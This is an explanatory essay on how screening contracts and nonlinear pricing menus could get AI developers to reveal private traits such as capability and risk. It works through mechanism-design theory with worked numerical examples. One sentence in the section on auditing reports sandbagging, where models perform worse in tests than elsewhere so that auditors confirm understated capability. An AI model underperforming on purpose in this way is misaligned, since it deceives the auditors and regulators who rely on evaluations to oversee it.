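# Screening contracts and AI developers' disclosures: what nonlinear pricing with several private traits can certify

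## What would a screening contract ask of an AI developer?

A screening contract is a menu of options that a party lacking some information offers to a party who has it. If the menu is well designed, parties in different situations choose different options, and their choices reveal information they would not have volunteered. Insurance is a common example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), announcing the economics prize for George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, described insurers who sort customers into risk classes by offering a much lower premium to anyone who accepts a higher deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. This trade appeals more to careful drivers, who expect to pay the deductible rarely, than to drivers who expect accidents.

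Economists have worked on such menus since the 1970s. Rochet and Stole, in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, list taxation, the regulation of firms, government procurement and auctions among the uses. Applying the idea to artificial intelligence is newer. A regulator might let an AI developer choose between a wide release with a large fee and a limited release with a small one, and learn something about the model from the choice. Whether this could get developers to reveal how capable and dangerous their models are depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the developers already know.

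### What the developer knows

Developers know much that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, gives as examples what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their systems did in internal tests. Companies keep much of this to themselves. The leading ones also run internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

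By late 2026 that last gap looked wide. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and companies struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources are unnamed, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

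A model that stays inside the company may leave none of the traces that a regulator can follow up when a product is on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a law's application to a developer can depend on how much computing power the developer used or what its system can do, even though the regulator often has no authority to demand that information until it has established that the law applies.

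In a screening contract, the developer's private knowledge covers the model's capability, the likelihood and severity of the harms it might cause, and the cost of preventing them. People tend to forget that prevention has a cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filters that block dangerous requests need extra computing power, and stronger safeguards can make a system less useful. Only the developer has a good idea of how large these effects are for its own product.

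Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release often fail to predict its behaviour in the real world. A developer's private information is therefore only a better guess than anyone else's, and no contract can extract more than the developer knows.

Developers may withhold information when simply asked for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes their reasons. Details about computing power could show competitors where research is heading. Admitting that models work for long stretches without human oversight could attract unwelcome attention from the public or regulators. Charnock et al. think companies can manage most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors in private, but acknowledge that private channels cannot remove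 the risk that the regulator dislikes what it reads. A screening contract has to deal with the developer's remaining concern about what the regulator will do with its answers.

Insurers and customers, like regulators, lack information about AI developers. An insurer that covers a developer's liability would want to know the risk before setting a premium. According to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), a customer who gets a poor result cannot tell bad luck from a provider that has deliberately degraded the service. The customer's problem is hidden conduct, whereas screening menus deal with hidden traits, such as how capable or risky a model already is.

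### A developer with two traits

A small model makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. Suppose a developer has a model with two traits that only the developer knows. The capability trait, *c*, is what each unit of deployment earns. The risk trait, *r*, governs how quickly the developer's own losses grow as deployment widens: legal claims, incident response, safeguards, customers who leave. The developer chooses a deployment scope *q*, which could stand for the number of users or the range of permitted uses, and pays a fee *p(q)* that depends on the scope. Its payoff is

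*cq − rq² − p(q)*.

Rochet and Stole discuss the same formula, in different notation, for a monopolist whose customers' demand curves differ in both height and slope. The squared term makes losses quadruple when the scope doubles, a convenient assumption that nobody has measured for AI.

The pair (*c*, *r*) is the developer's *type*, which covers everything that affects its payoff and that the regulator does not know. But many harms from AI fall on third parties, and legal liability for them remains unclear. If third parties bore all of the harm, a developer with a dangerous model and a developer with a safe one would value every combination of scope and fee identically, and the regulator could not use any menu of scopes and fees to tell them apart. A regulator who wants to screen for risk therefore first has to make risk expensive for the developer, for example through liability or a bond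 that the developer forfeits after an incident.

The *menu* is the set of options on offer, here pairs of a deployment scope and a fee. An *instrument* is a term that the regulator can vary from one option to another. Scope is the instrument here, but it could also be the level of safeguards or the intensity of audits. The *transfer* is the money that changes hands, which is a fee here but could be a subsidy, a bond or a fine elsewhere. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a more elaborate version, in which the menu is a set of licences and the transfer is a fee for entering the market. Each licence caps the price a provider may charge according to how its model performs on test data.

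Now some numbers. Say the regulator knows that *r* is 1, and knows that *c* is either 4 or 8 but not which. It offers a narrow option (scope 2, fee 4) and a broad one (scope 4, fee 7). The developer's payoffs are then:

| Developer | Narrow option | Broad option | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 4 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| *c* = 8 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

This menu is *incentive compatible*, meaning each type does at least as well with the option meant for it as with any other option open to it. The less capable developer would lose money on the broad release, while the more capable one prefers it by only 1.

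It also meets the *participation constraint*: each type does at least as well by accepting the contract as by taking its outside option, which is whatever it would do otherwise. Here the outside option is to stay out and earn nothing, and the less capable developer just breaks even. Real outside options are harder to identify. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for safety testing. Its outside option was to go ahead without the test. Later that month the same institute was set to miss out on new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the choice was not purely theirs. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the White House had asked both firms to wait until American authorities had tested the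 models. When a regulator in one country offers a contract, another country's government may affect the developer's outside option.

Sometimes the regulator wants a developer to decline the contract. Singh and colleagues look for licences under which a provider that breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back its entry fee, and so chooses not to enter.

The *information rent* is the surplus a type keeps because the regulator cannot observe it. If the regulator could see that *c* was 8, it could charge 16 for the broad option and leave the developer with nothing. Because it can't, any fee above 8 would make the developer choose the narrow option, where it keeps 8. With the fee at 7, the developer keeps 9. The regulator could shrink this rent by making the narrow option less attractive, but that would leave the less capable developer worse off. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out in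 1978 how far a profit-seeking seller should go in doing this.

The example is well behaved because it satisfies *single crossing*, which means that we can rank types by what they would pay for a little more of the allocation, and that the ranking is the same at every level of it. With *r* fixed at 1, a developer would pay about *c* − 2*q* for each small extra unit of scope. The developer with *c* = 8 would therefore pay 4 more per unit than the developer with *c* = 4, however wide the deployment already is. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, points out that most applications lack this property, particularly when types differ in several ways.

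### Truthful, separating, verified

So far the developer has only picked an option, without telling the regulator anything. The regulator could just as well ask the developer for its *c*, and promise the narrow option to anyone who answers 4 and the broad option to anyone who answers 8. A developer that lied would get an option it had already passed over in the original menu, so it would gain nothing by lying.

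This is the *revelation principle*. Whatever outcome any menu produces when developers choose in their own interest, the regulator can also produce by asking for the type directly, in a way that makes honesty a best reply. This holds only if the regulator keeps its promise about what follows each answer and doesn't later use the answer to impose stricter terms. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), an introduction to that year's economics prize, traces the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973, with extensions by Roger Myerson and others at the end of the decade. The principle is most useful in research, because anyone looking for the best possible scheme can search only among questionnaires that developers would answer honestly, then translate the best one into a realistic contract.

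The principle doesn't guarantee that regulators can always get the truth in a useful sense. If the broad option is removed and the menu contains only scope 2 at a fee of 4, both developers still accept. This menu can be rewritten as a questionnaire in which the developer reports its *c* and gets scope 2 at a fee of 4 whatever it says. Honesty is a best reply, but so is every lie, because the report doesn't affect the outcome. The scheme is therefore incentive compatible, but the regulator learns only that the developer was willing to sign.

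The one-option menu is an extreme case of *bunching*, where different types receive the same option. Bunching can also be partial, with some types choosing distinct options and others sharing one. The best menu for the regulator may well include some bunching, so proving that a scheme is incentive compatible does not establish how much the regulator will learn.

Three strengths of disclosure are therefore worth distinguishing. A disclosure is *truthful* if the developer does best by being honest. It is *separating* if different types of developer make different choices, so that an observer can infer the type from the choice. It is *verified* if somebody has checked it against independent evidence. The developer's choice from the two-option menu above is truthful and separating, but not verified.

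The missing check matters because the regulator's inference from a choice is only as accurate as its assumptions about which developers might be choosing. Suppose it was wrong to think that *r* is always 1. A developer with *c* = 6 and *r* = ½ would earn 6 from the narrow option and 9 from the broad one, so it chooses the broad one. A developer with *c* = 12 and *r* = 1½ would earn 14 and 17, so it also chooses the broad one. In both cases the regulator concludes that *c* is 8 and *r* is 1. It misreads the capability of both developers and misses a threefold difference in risk, although neither developer said anything false.

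More options for scope would not fix this. If the fee rises smoothly with scope, the developer expands until the value of a little more scope equals the extra fee, so *c* − 2*rq* = *p′(q)*, where *p′(q)* is the rate at which the fee rises with scope. The regulator sees *q* and knows the fee schedule, but it has only one equation for two unknowns, *c* and *r*. For example, under a flat fee low enough for both to take part, a developer with *c* = 4 and *r* = 1 and a developer with *c* = 8 and *r* = 2 both choose scope 2.

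Honest mistakes are another reason to check. If a company's own tests missed a dangerous capability, its report can be wrong even though the company believes it.

### Signalling, disclosure and auditing

People easily confuse screening with several other arrangements that bring out private information. The closest is signalling, which differs in who moves first. In *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) use "signalling" when the informed side moves first and "screening" when the uninformed side does. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, makes the same distinction by when the contract is offered. Someone who takes a revealing action before the offer is signalling, and someone who takes it afterwards is responding to a screen.

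The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its longer scientific background to the prize, gives the example of a firm that pays dividends despite the extra tax to show that it is profitable. An AI developer might similarly pay for months of outside testing before any regulator has set terms. Developers with dangerous models could also pay for such testing, so it reveals little unless it costs them more than it costs developers with safe models, perhaps because they expect to fail and have to start again.

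The order of moves also affects the results. Stiglitz and Weiss show that under screening some contracts can make a profit and others a loss, whereas under signalling every contract breaks even. This difference disappears if preferences satisfy roughly a two-dimensional version of single crossing and some technical conditions. A regulator that screens has more control because it writes the options itself and can leave out any it would regret, but it has to guess beforehand which types of developer exist and what they care about.

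Voluntary disclosure involves no menu. In September 2026 OpenAI published reports of six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Such reports can be honest and useful, but when a company decides what to report, and no fee or permission depends on what it reports, outsiders can't infer that it reported every incident. A legal duty to report, such as California's requirement that large developers submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, removes some of that discretion but doesn't offer the developer a choice that would reveal its type.

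The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines audits as formal reviews, by an internal or external party, of how a model performs or whether an organisation follows its own policies and outside standards. An auditor who can examine the model directly does not have to rely on the developer's incentive to be honest, so an audit can verify a truthful report. But some models have performed worse in tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and an auditor who sees only the weaker performance will confirm a report that understates what the model can do.

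A regulator can combine audits with screening by varying audit intensity across the contracts it offers. For example, one contract could allow a wide release with frequent audits, and another a narrow release with few. A developer that expects its model to pass has less to lose from the first option than one that expects problems, so auditors could use the developer's choice as a hint about where to look.

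## How does a price menu reveal one private trait?

In the two-option example, the regulator could shrink the more capable developer's rent by making the narrow option slightly worse, while losing almost no revenue. Suppose the narrow scope falls from 2 to 1.9. The less capable developer places little value on the lost scope and will still pay 3.99 instead of 4. The more capable developer values it much more, so the narrow option would now leave it only 7.6 instead of 8. The highest fee the regulator can charge for the broad option therefore rises from 8 to 8.4. The regulator loses 0.01 in fees from the less capable developer and gains 0.4 from the more capable one.

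Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, found the same trade-off in a monopolist's product line. The loss grows with the square of the cut, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a seller who wants only revenue always makes some cut. The size of the cut depends on how common each type is. If less capable developers are three times as common as more capable ones, the narrow scope that earns the most revenue is 4/3. If the two are equally common, the regulator earns the most by withdrawing the narrow option and serving only the more capable developer.

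### Deriving the best menu

Mussa and Rosen's main model has a continuous range of types. A seller offers goods of different quality *q*. Each good costs *C(q)* to make, and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last. Each buyer takes at most one good, and a buyer of type *t* who pays *p* for quality *q* gets a payoff of *tq − p*. The seller can't see *t* but knows its distribution. *F(t)* is the share of buyers with types at or below *t*, and the density *f(t)* measures how common types near *t* are. For an AI developer, *q* would be the deployment scope and *t* the value of each unit of scope.

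The derivation starts from the indirect utility *U(t)*, the payoff a buyer gets from the best option on the menu. If *t* rises slightly, the buyer's payoff from the current choice rises at the rate *q*. Switching to a slightly different option adds almost nothing, since the current one was already the best. So *U′(t) = q(t)*, which economists call the envelope formula. Adding up these increases from the lowest type, *t₀*, gives

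*U(t) = U(t₀) + ∫ q(s) ds*,

where the integral runs from *t₀* to *t*. A buyer's rent therefore depends on the qualities that the seller offers to everyone below.

Next, the seller has to make sure that no type prefers an option meant for another. With ten types there are 90 such comparisons, since each type could imitate nine others. Single crossing gets rid of most of them. An extra unit of quality is worth *t* to a buyer at every level of quality, so higher types always want it more. If two types *t* and *t′* each prefer their own option, adding the two inequalities gives

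*(t′ − t)(q(t′) − q(t)) ≥ 0*,

which means that the higher type can't get lower quality.

The converse also holds. Suppose quality never falls as *t* rises and the rents follow the envelope formula. A buyer of type *t′* who takes the option meant for a lower type *t* then gives up

*U(t′) − U(t) − (t′ − t)q(t) = ∫ [q(s) − q(t)] ds*,

with the integral running from *t* to *t′*. This can't be negative, because every *q(s)* in that range is at least *q(t)*. The same argument rules out imitating a higher type. If no buyer gains from a small lie, then, no buyer gains from a large one either. Rochet and Stole show that with ten types the seller can work with nine constraints, each stopping a type from imitating the one just below, and then check that quality never falls.

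The seller's profit on a buyer is the total surplus, *tq − C(q)*, minus the buyer's rent. The average rent looks awkward because each buyer's rent depends on everyone below, but integration by parts turns it around:

average rent = *U(t₀) + ∫ q(t)[1 − F(t)] dt*.

One more unit of quality for type *t* raises the rent of every buyer above *t*, and those buyers make up a share 1 − *F(t)* of the total. Average profit is therefore

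*∫ { [t − (1 − F(t))/f(t)] q(t) − C(q(t)) } f(t) dt − U(t₀)*.

The expression in curly brackets is the *virtual surplus*, meaning the surplus from serving type *t* after charging that type for the rent it creates higher up. The part in square brackets is the *virtual value*. Rents have now dropped out of the problem, apart from *U(t₀)*, so the seller can choose the best quality for each type separately:

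*C′(q(t)) = t − (1 − F(t))/f(t)*.

At the highest type, *F* is 1 and the correction disappears. That buyer gets the efficient quality, where a small increase would cost the seller as much as it is worth to the buyer, because there is no higher type who would gain rent from it. All other buyers get less than the efficient quality. The seller sets *U(t₀)* to zero, so the lowest type keeps no rent.

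### Reading the trait from the choice

Suppose *t* is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and *C(q) = q²/2*. Then *F(t) = t − 1* and *f(t) = 1*, so the virtual value is *t − (2 − t) = 2t − 2*. Marginal cost is *q*, and setting it equal to the virtual value gives *q = 2t − 2*. Adding up the qualities assigned to types below *t* gives a rent of *(t − 1)²*, and subtracting this from *tq* gives the price, *t² − 1*. As a function of quality, the price is *p(q) = q + q²/4*.

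| Type *t* | Efficient quality | Quality sold | Price | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If every buyer received the efficient quality, the average surplus would be 7/6. Under this menu the seller earns 2/3 on average and buyers keep 1/3. The remaining 1/6 is lost because the seller sells most buyers a worse product than they would be willing to pay for.

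An observer who knows the price schedule can infer a buyer's trait, *t*, from their purchase. Buyers raise *q* until the price of the next unit equals its value to them, so *t = p′(q) = 1 + q/2*. Someone who buys quality 1 must have *t* = 1.5. The menu "certifies" the trait in the sense that the choice is truthful and separating, without anyone measuring the trait.

The inference doesn't depend on the distribution of types. A seller who misjudged *F* would post a less profitable menu, but an observer could still infer *t* from the slope of the price schedule, as long as the menu separated the types. An observer who uses the wrong formula for the buyer's payoff will misread the type, as the regulator did when it wrongly took *r* to be 1.

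Buyers who refuse every offer reveal less. Suppose *t* were spread evenly between 0 and 2 instead. The formula would give the same qualities above *t* = 1, and the seller would serve nobody below it. Mussa and Rosen point out that this monopolist sells to only half of the buyers, whereas a competitive market would serve them all. An observer who saw a buyer refuse would learn only that *t* is no higher than 1.

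The result carries over to the AI developer whose payoff is *cq − rq² − p(q)*, if the regulator knows *r*. Rochet and Stole note that the best allocation is the same whether the squared term is a cost to the seller or a loss to the buyer. So if *r* is ½, *c* is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the regulator wants to maximize revenue, it should again aim for *q = 2c − 2*. The fee is now *q − q²/4*, which flattens out at wide scopes because the developer's own losses already discourage expansion. A developer that chooses scope 1 pays 0.75 and reveals that its *c* is 1.5.

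### Ironing

The formula for quality can break the rule that higher types never get lower quality. This happens when the virtual value falls as *t* rises. Mussa and Rosen trace such falls to ranges of *t* where the density of buyers drops steeply. A population with many AI developers of modest capability and a few very capable ones could have such a drop.

For example, suppose four-fifths of buyers are spread evenly between 1 and 1.5, and the other fifth between 1.5 and 2, with the same cost as before. The formula gives a buyer just below 1.5 a quality of nearly 1.375, but a buyer just above 1.5 only about 1. No prices could make both buyers choose these options, because the buyer above 1.5 would always value the extra quality more.

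The solution is *ironing*, which flattens the part of the quality schedule that would otherwise dip. The seller pools buyers between *t* = 1.4375 and *t* = 1.625, about 15% of the total, and sells them all quality 1.25. Virtual value is above marginal cost for some of these buyers and below it for others, but equals it on average. The price schedule has a corner at quality 1.25, where the price of extra quality jumps from 1.4375 to 1.625 per unit, so buyers with *t* between those numbers all choose that quality.

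An observer who sees someone buy quality 1.25 can therefore tell only that *t* lies in that interval. Any other purchase still reveals *t* exactly. Mussa and Rosen prove that the seller never pools the highest types. *Contracting for Information* (2026) irons a finite list of types by the same averaging and also leaves the most efficient type in a group of its own. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) credits Mussa and Rosen with inventing ironing and extends it to several traits under the name "sweeping".

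Ironing fixes a schedule that isn't increasing, but without single crossing even an increasing schedule can fail. *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (2026) gives an example in which expert consumers value extra quality more than novices do when quality is high, but less when it is low. The usual formula produces a smoothly increasing schedule, but the proposed optimum sells one quality to the least expert consumers, a distinctly higher one to the next group, and nothing in between. Quality varies smoothly only for consumers more expert than these two groups. In Mussa and Rosen's model, such a gap is never profitable.

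### A regulator instead of a seller

A regulator usually cares about more than revenue. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) adapts the method to a firm that knows its production cost when the regulator doesn't. The firm reports its cost, and the regulator sets a price and a subsidy that depend on the report. The regulator wants to maximise consumer surplus plus α times the firm's profit, where α is between 0 and 1.

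In this model the firm with the *low* cost collects the rent, because it can claim to have a high cost and keep the difference. The conditions for honesty are a mirror image of Mussa and Rosen's. As Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025), in *Robust Procurement*, put it, output must never rise with cost, and the firm's rent must equal its rent at the highest cost plus the sum of the outputs assigned to all costs above its own. One more unit of output at cost *c* now raises the rent of the share *F(c)* of firms with lower costs. The regulator values each dollar of this rent at α but would value it at 1 in consumers' hands, so it counts the difference as a cost. If *P(q)* is the price at which consumers buy *q* units, the best policy satisfies

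*P(q(c)) = c + (1 − α)F(c)/f(c)*.

When α is 0, the regulator tries as hard to limit rent as Mussa and Rosen's seller does. The correction shrinks as α rises and disappears when α reaches 1.

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with two possible costs that makes it easy to see what changes. Suppose the cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, there are no fixed costs, and consumers buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. The low-cost firm always charges 2. The other results depend on α:

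| Weight on profit (α) | High-cost firm's price | High-cost firm's output | Low-cost firm's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| ½ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The regulator learns the firm's cost in every row, since the two firms charge different prices. A higher α makes production more efficient but gives the low-cost firm a larger rent. It also reduces the need for ironing. At α = 1 the price equals the firm's cost and so always rises with it, which means the regulator never has to pool types for the reason Mussa and Rosen's seller does.

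A regulator with α = 1 doesn't need to know the distribution of costs. Armstrong and Sappington describe a 1979 scheme by Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat in which the regulator pays the firm the entire consumer surplus at whatever price the firm sets. Because the firm receives all of the total surplus, it maximises that surplus by charging its true marginal cost. In the example, it would keep 32 if its cost were 2 and 18 if its cost were 4. Learning the firm's cost this way is expensive, so the scheme appeals only to a regulator that doesn't care who gets the money.

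A regulator can sometimes get firms to report their costs truthfully without leaving them any rent. Suppose everyone knows that the firm with the lower cost per unit has the higher fixed cost, perhaps because it bought better equipment. If that firm claims a high cost per unit, it also claims a low fixed cost and so gives up some of its subsidy. In the example, when the gap in fixed costs is between 12 and 16, the temptations to overstate each cost cancel out, so the regulator can set price equal to marginal cost, reimburse the fixed cost and leave neither firm any rent. Armstrong and Sappington call these countervailing incentives. The result depends on the regulator knowing how the two costs are related, so that there is still only one unknown.

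In Baron and Myerson's model, the firm reports its cost truthfully, and its report usually distinguishes it from firms with different costs, but the regulator never sees the cost and so can't verify the report. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied a regulator that can observe the cost per unit but not how much the firm spent to reduce it. Armstrong and Sappington explain that the price then equals the observed cost, and the distortion moves from the price to the cost itself. The regulator lets a firm that finds savings difficult run at an inefficiently high cost, so that a firm that finds them easier has less reason to imitate it. Observing the unit cost gives the regulator a better contract, but the firm still earns rent from what remains hidden.

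### When the regulator can't pay or doesn't know the odds

The low-cost firm in the table sells at cost, so its whole rent comes from a subsidy, which many regulators can't pay. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) studies a regulator that can tax but not subsidise. It finds that output can then be distorted even when α is 1, because the regulator can reward a low-cost firm only by giving it more freedom over its price. Under some conditions, the best policy leaves prices below a benchmark untaxed and taxes higher prices at increasing rates. Firms with intermediate costs then all charge the benchmark price, so their choice of price doesn't reveal which of them have lower costs.

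Removing taxes as well leads to more pooling. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, give conditions under which the best policy is an ordinary price cap. The higher-cost firms that stay in business all charge the cap, while firms with lower costs may charge less. An AI regulator that could limit deployment but not charge or pay for it would be in a similar position. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (2026) is even closer to that case, because its regulator can only choose which capacities a firm may build. Such a regulator cannot attract firms that would stay out of an unregulated market.

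Baron and Myerson's regulator also needs to know how likely each cost is. A regulator would struggle to estimate comparable probabilities from only a handful of leading AI developers. Mishra and colleagues consider a designer who has an estimate but must satisfy an authority that distrusts it. When only the cost distribution is in doubt, and the estimate is well behaved, the solution is Baron and Myerson's policy plus a minimum output equal to the efficient output of the highest-cost firm. The minimum protects the authority in case high-cost firms are more common than the designer thinks. However, it also leads a range of high-cost firms to produce the same amount, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

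## What does truth-telling require when several traits are private?

With one private trait, a regulator can test an allocation by checking that higher types never get less. With two traits, there may be no higher type. One developer's model can be both more capable and riskier than another's, so it isn't obvious which should get the wider deployment. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) gives a test that doesn't require ranking the types.

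### The cycle condition

Suppose the regulator has decided which allocation each type should get, and wants to know whether any fees would make developers report honestly. Type *i* gets allocation *yᵢ*, which is worth *bᵢ(yᵢ)* to it, and pays a fee *pᵢ*, so its payoff is *bᵢ(yᵢ) − pᵢ*. This payoff is *quasi-linear*, meaning that an extra dollar of fee lowers it by one dollar for every developer, however much the developer already pays. Rochet's theorem assumes nothing else about what developers value.

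Type *i* won't take the option meant for type *j* as long as

*pⱼ − pᵢ ≥ bᵢ(yⱼ) − bᵢ(yᵢ)*.

The right-hand side is what *i* would gain from the other allocation before fees, so the other option must cost at least that much more. Now suppose type 1 considers type 2's option, type 2 considers type 3's, and type 3 considers type 1's. Adding the three inequalities makes the fees cancel, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. What remains is

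*[b₁(y₂) − b₁(y₁)] + [b₂(y₃) − b₂(y₂)] + [b₃(y₁) − b₃(y₃)] ≤ 0*.

The same argument works for a cycle of any length. An allocation is *cyclically monotone* if it satisfies the resulting condition for every cycle. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains the condition in terms of total surplus, which must never increase when the allocations are passed round a cycle of types. If any cycle violates this condition, no fees can make honesty a best reply.

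The theorem's harder half is that passing every cycle is enough. The proof constructs the fees, and it is easiest to follow in terms of payoffs. If *Uᵢ* is type *i*'s payoff, the honesty constraint becomes

*Uᵢ − Uⱼ ≥ bᵢ(yⱼ) − bⱼ(yⱼ)*.

Truth-telling requires type *i*'s payoff to be at least *j*'s payoff plus the difference between what *j*'s allocation is worth to *i* and what it is worth to *j*. We can treat the types as towns, with a one-way road from *j* to *i* whose length is that difference, which may be negative. A starting town represents staying out and has a road of length zero to every type. We can then set each type's payoff equal to the length of the longest route to it from the start.

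A longest route exists because the cycle condition rules out loops of positive length, so going around a loop never makes a route longer. The payoffs also satisfy every honesty constraint. The longest route to *j*, followed by the road from *j* to *i*, is one of the routes to *i*, so *Uᵢ* is at least their combined length. The fee for each option is its value to the type it is meant for, minus that type's payoff.

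Rochet and Stole show that these are the smallest payoffs that work, and that they don't depend on how common each type is. A regulator that has chosen an allocation can therefore set its fees without estimating those frequencies. The construction assumes that every type can imitate every other. If some can't, the roads for those imitations disappear and fewer cycles need checking.

Quasi-linearity is a strong assumption, since a fine that barely affects a large company could ruin a start-up. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, extend the theorem to payoffs that are not quasi-linear. Their version starts with one type's payoff from honesty, calculates what the next type would get by imitating it, and continues around the cycle. The allocation passes if no cycle ends with a higher payoff than it began with. Some transfer must still be able to make up for any change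 in allocation, which may not hold for a developer with little money.

### Three developers who pass every pairwise check

Comparing developers two at a time is less work for a regulator than checking every cycle, but it can fail, as the following example shows.

Suppose a contract sets two instruments: the deployment scope, and how long the model may act without human supervision. Both are measured relative to an industry norm, so a negative number means less than usual. A developer's type *t = (t₁, t₂)* is what it would pay for a unit of each, and its payoff is *t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ − p*, or *t·q − p* for short. Developers A, B and C sit 120° apart on a circle of radius 1. The regulator gives each the allocation found by rotating its own position by 75°, A's towards B, B's towards C and C's towards A. Before fees, the options are worth:

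| Developer | A's option | B's option | C's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| C | −0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Between A and B, B prefers A's allocation to its own by 0.45, so A's option must cost at least 0.45 more than B's. A prefers its own allocation to B's by 1.22, so it will pay up to 1.22 more for it. Both report truthfully at any price difference between 0.45 and 1.22. The other two pairs also have price differences that work, so every pairwise check passes.

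But the three requirements conflict. A's fee must be at least 0.45 above B's, B's at least 0.45 above C's, and C's at least 0.45 above A's. Together, they require A's fee to exceed itself by 1.34, the cycle sum. The negative values don't matter, because adding the same constants to every type, or to every allocation, leaves the sum unchanged. For rotations of up to 60°, suitable fees exist. Between 60° and 90°, no fees work because the cycle condition fails, even though every pair of types passes the pairwise test.

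A regulator that negotiated each pair of fees separately would not notice a problem until it published the whole menu. If it charged 1.6 for A's option, 0.8 for B's and nothing for C's, B and C would choose as intended. But A would take C's option, and the regulator would mistake A for C.

When payoffs are linear in the traits, as they are here, pairwise checks are enough if the regulator assigns only finitely many different allocations and the possible types form a convex set, meaning one that contains every type on the straight line between any two of its members. Passing every check then guarantees that suitable fees exist. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved this in 2005, and *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2024) extends their result.

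This is consistent with the example, because three isolated points are not a convex set. Filling in the triangle between them adds a developer at the centre, which places no value on either instrument. If the regulator gives it A's allocation, it will accept only if A's option costs no more than B's. But B is honest only if A's option costs at least 0.45 more than B's, so the centre and B fail the pairwise check. The centre likewise fails with C if it gets B's allocation, and with A if it gets C's. A regulator that relies on pairwise checks therefore has to include possible developers as well as existing ones.

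The finite number of allocations also matters. If every possible developer on or inside the circle had its own allocation, rotated by 75° from its position, the three-way cycle would still fail even though every pair would pass.

### Convexity and integrability

When payoffs have the form *t·q − p*, the cycle condition can also be stated geometrically. Each option can be plotted over the plane of types as a flat sheet whose height is the payoff a type would get from choosing it. Every type picks the highest sheet above it, so the indirect utility *U(t)* is the upper surface of all the sheets. This surface is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. Its slope in each direction is the amount of the corresponding instrument that the type gets, so *q(t) = ∇U(t)*, the gradient of *U*. At a crease, where sheets meet, the type is indifferent between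 them.

The converse is just as short. A convex surface never falls below its tangent plane at any point, so for any two types *t* and *t′*,

*U(t′) ≥ U(t) + (t′ − t)·q(t)*.

The right-hand side is what *t′* would get by imitating *t*, so no one gains from lying. In this bilinear case, suitable fees exist exactly when the allocation is the gradient of a convex function or, where that function has a kink, one of its subgradients. Rochet credits the mathematics to Tyrrell Rockafellar, who had already shown that such allocations are the cyclically monotone ones. With one trait, the condition reduces to *U′ = q*, where *q* never decreases, as in Mussa and Rosen's model.

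With two traits, being a gradient is a substantial restriction, called *integrability*. Both instruments have to come from the same surface, so where the allocation varies smoothly,

*∂q₁/∂t₂ = ∂q₂/∂t₁*.

In the example, the rate at which a developer's scope rises with its value for unsupervised running time must equal the rate at which its running time rises with its value for scope. The 75° rotation breaks this rule because the first rate is −0.97 and the second is 0.97. Integrability also means that the total change in rent along a path of types depends only on where the path starts and ends. Under the rotation, adding up the changes along a path that returns to its starting type would give that type a different rent from the one it started with.

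The developer with capability *c* and risk *r* also fits this framework. Its payoff, *cq − rq² − p(q)*, is linear in *c* and *r*, so

*∂U/∂c = q* and *∂U/∂r = −q²*.

A single instrument now determines both slopes, so the regulator has very little freedom. Suppose *c* ranges from 0 to 8 and *r* from 1 to 2, and the regulator wants developers with *r* = 1 to have scope *c*/4. These developers choose the scope at which *c* − 2*q* equals *p′(q)*, so the fee must be *q²* plus a constant. A developer with any other *r* then chooses *c*/(2(*r* + 1)), which is *c*/6 when *r* = 2.

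No fee would let a regulator limit the riskiest developers to *c*/8 instead. The regulator would have to give scope 1 to a developer with *c* = 8 and *r* = 2, and scope 1.25 to one with *c* = 5 and *r* = 1. But the riskier developer would pay up to 0.875 for the extra 0.25 of scope, and the safer one only about 0.69. Any fee high enough to deter the riskier developer from choosing the wider scope would also deter the safer one.

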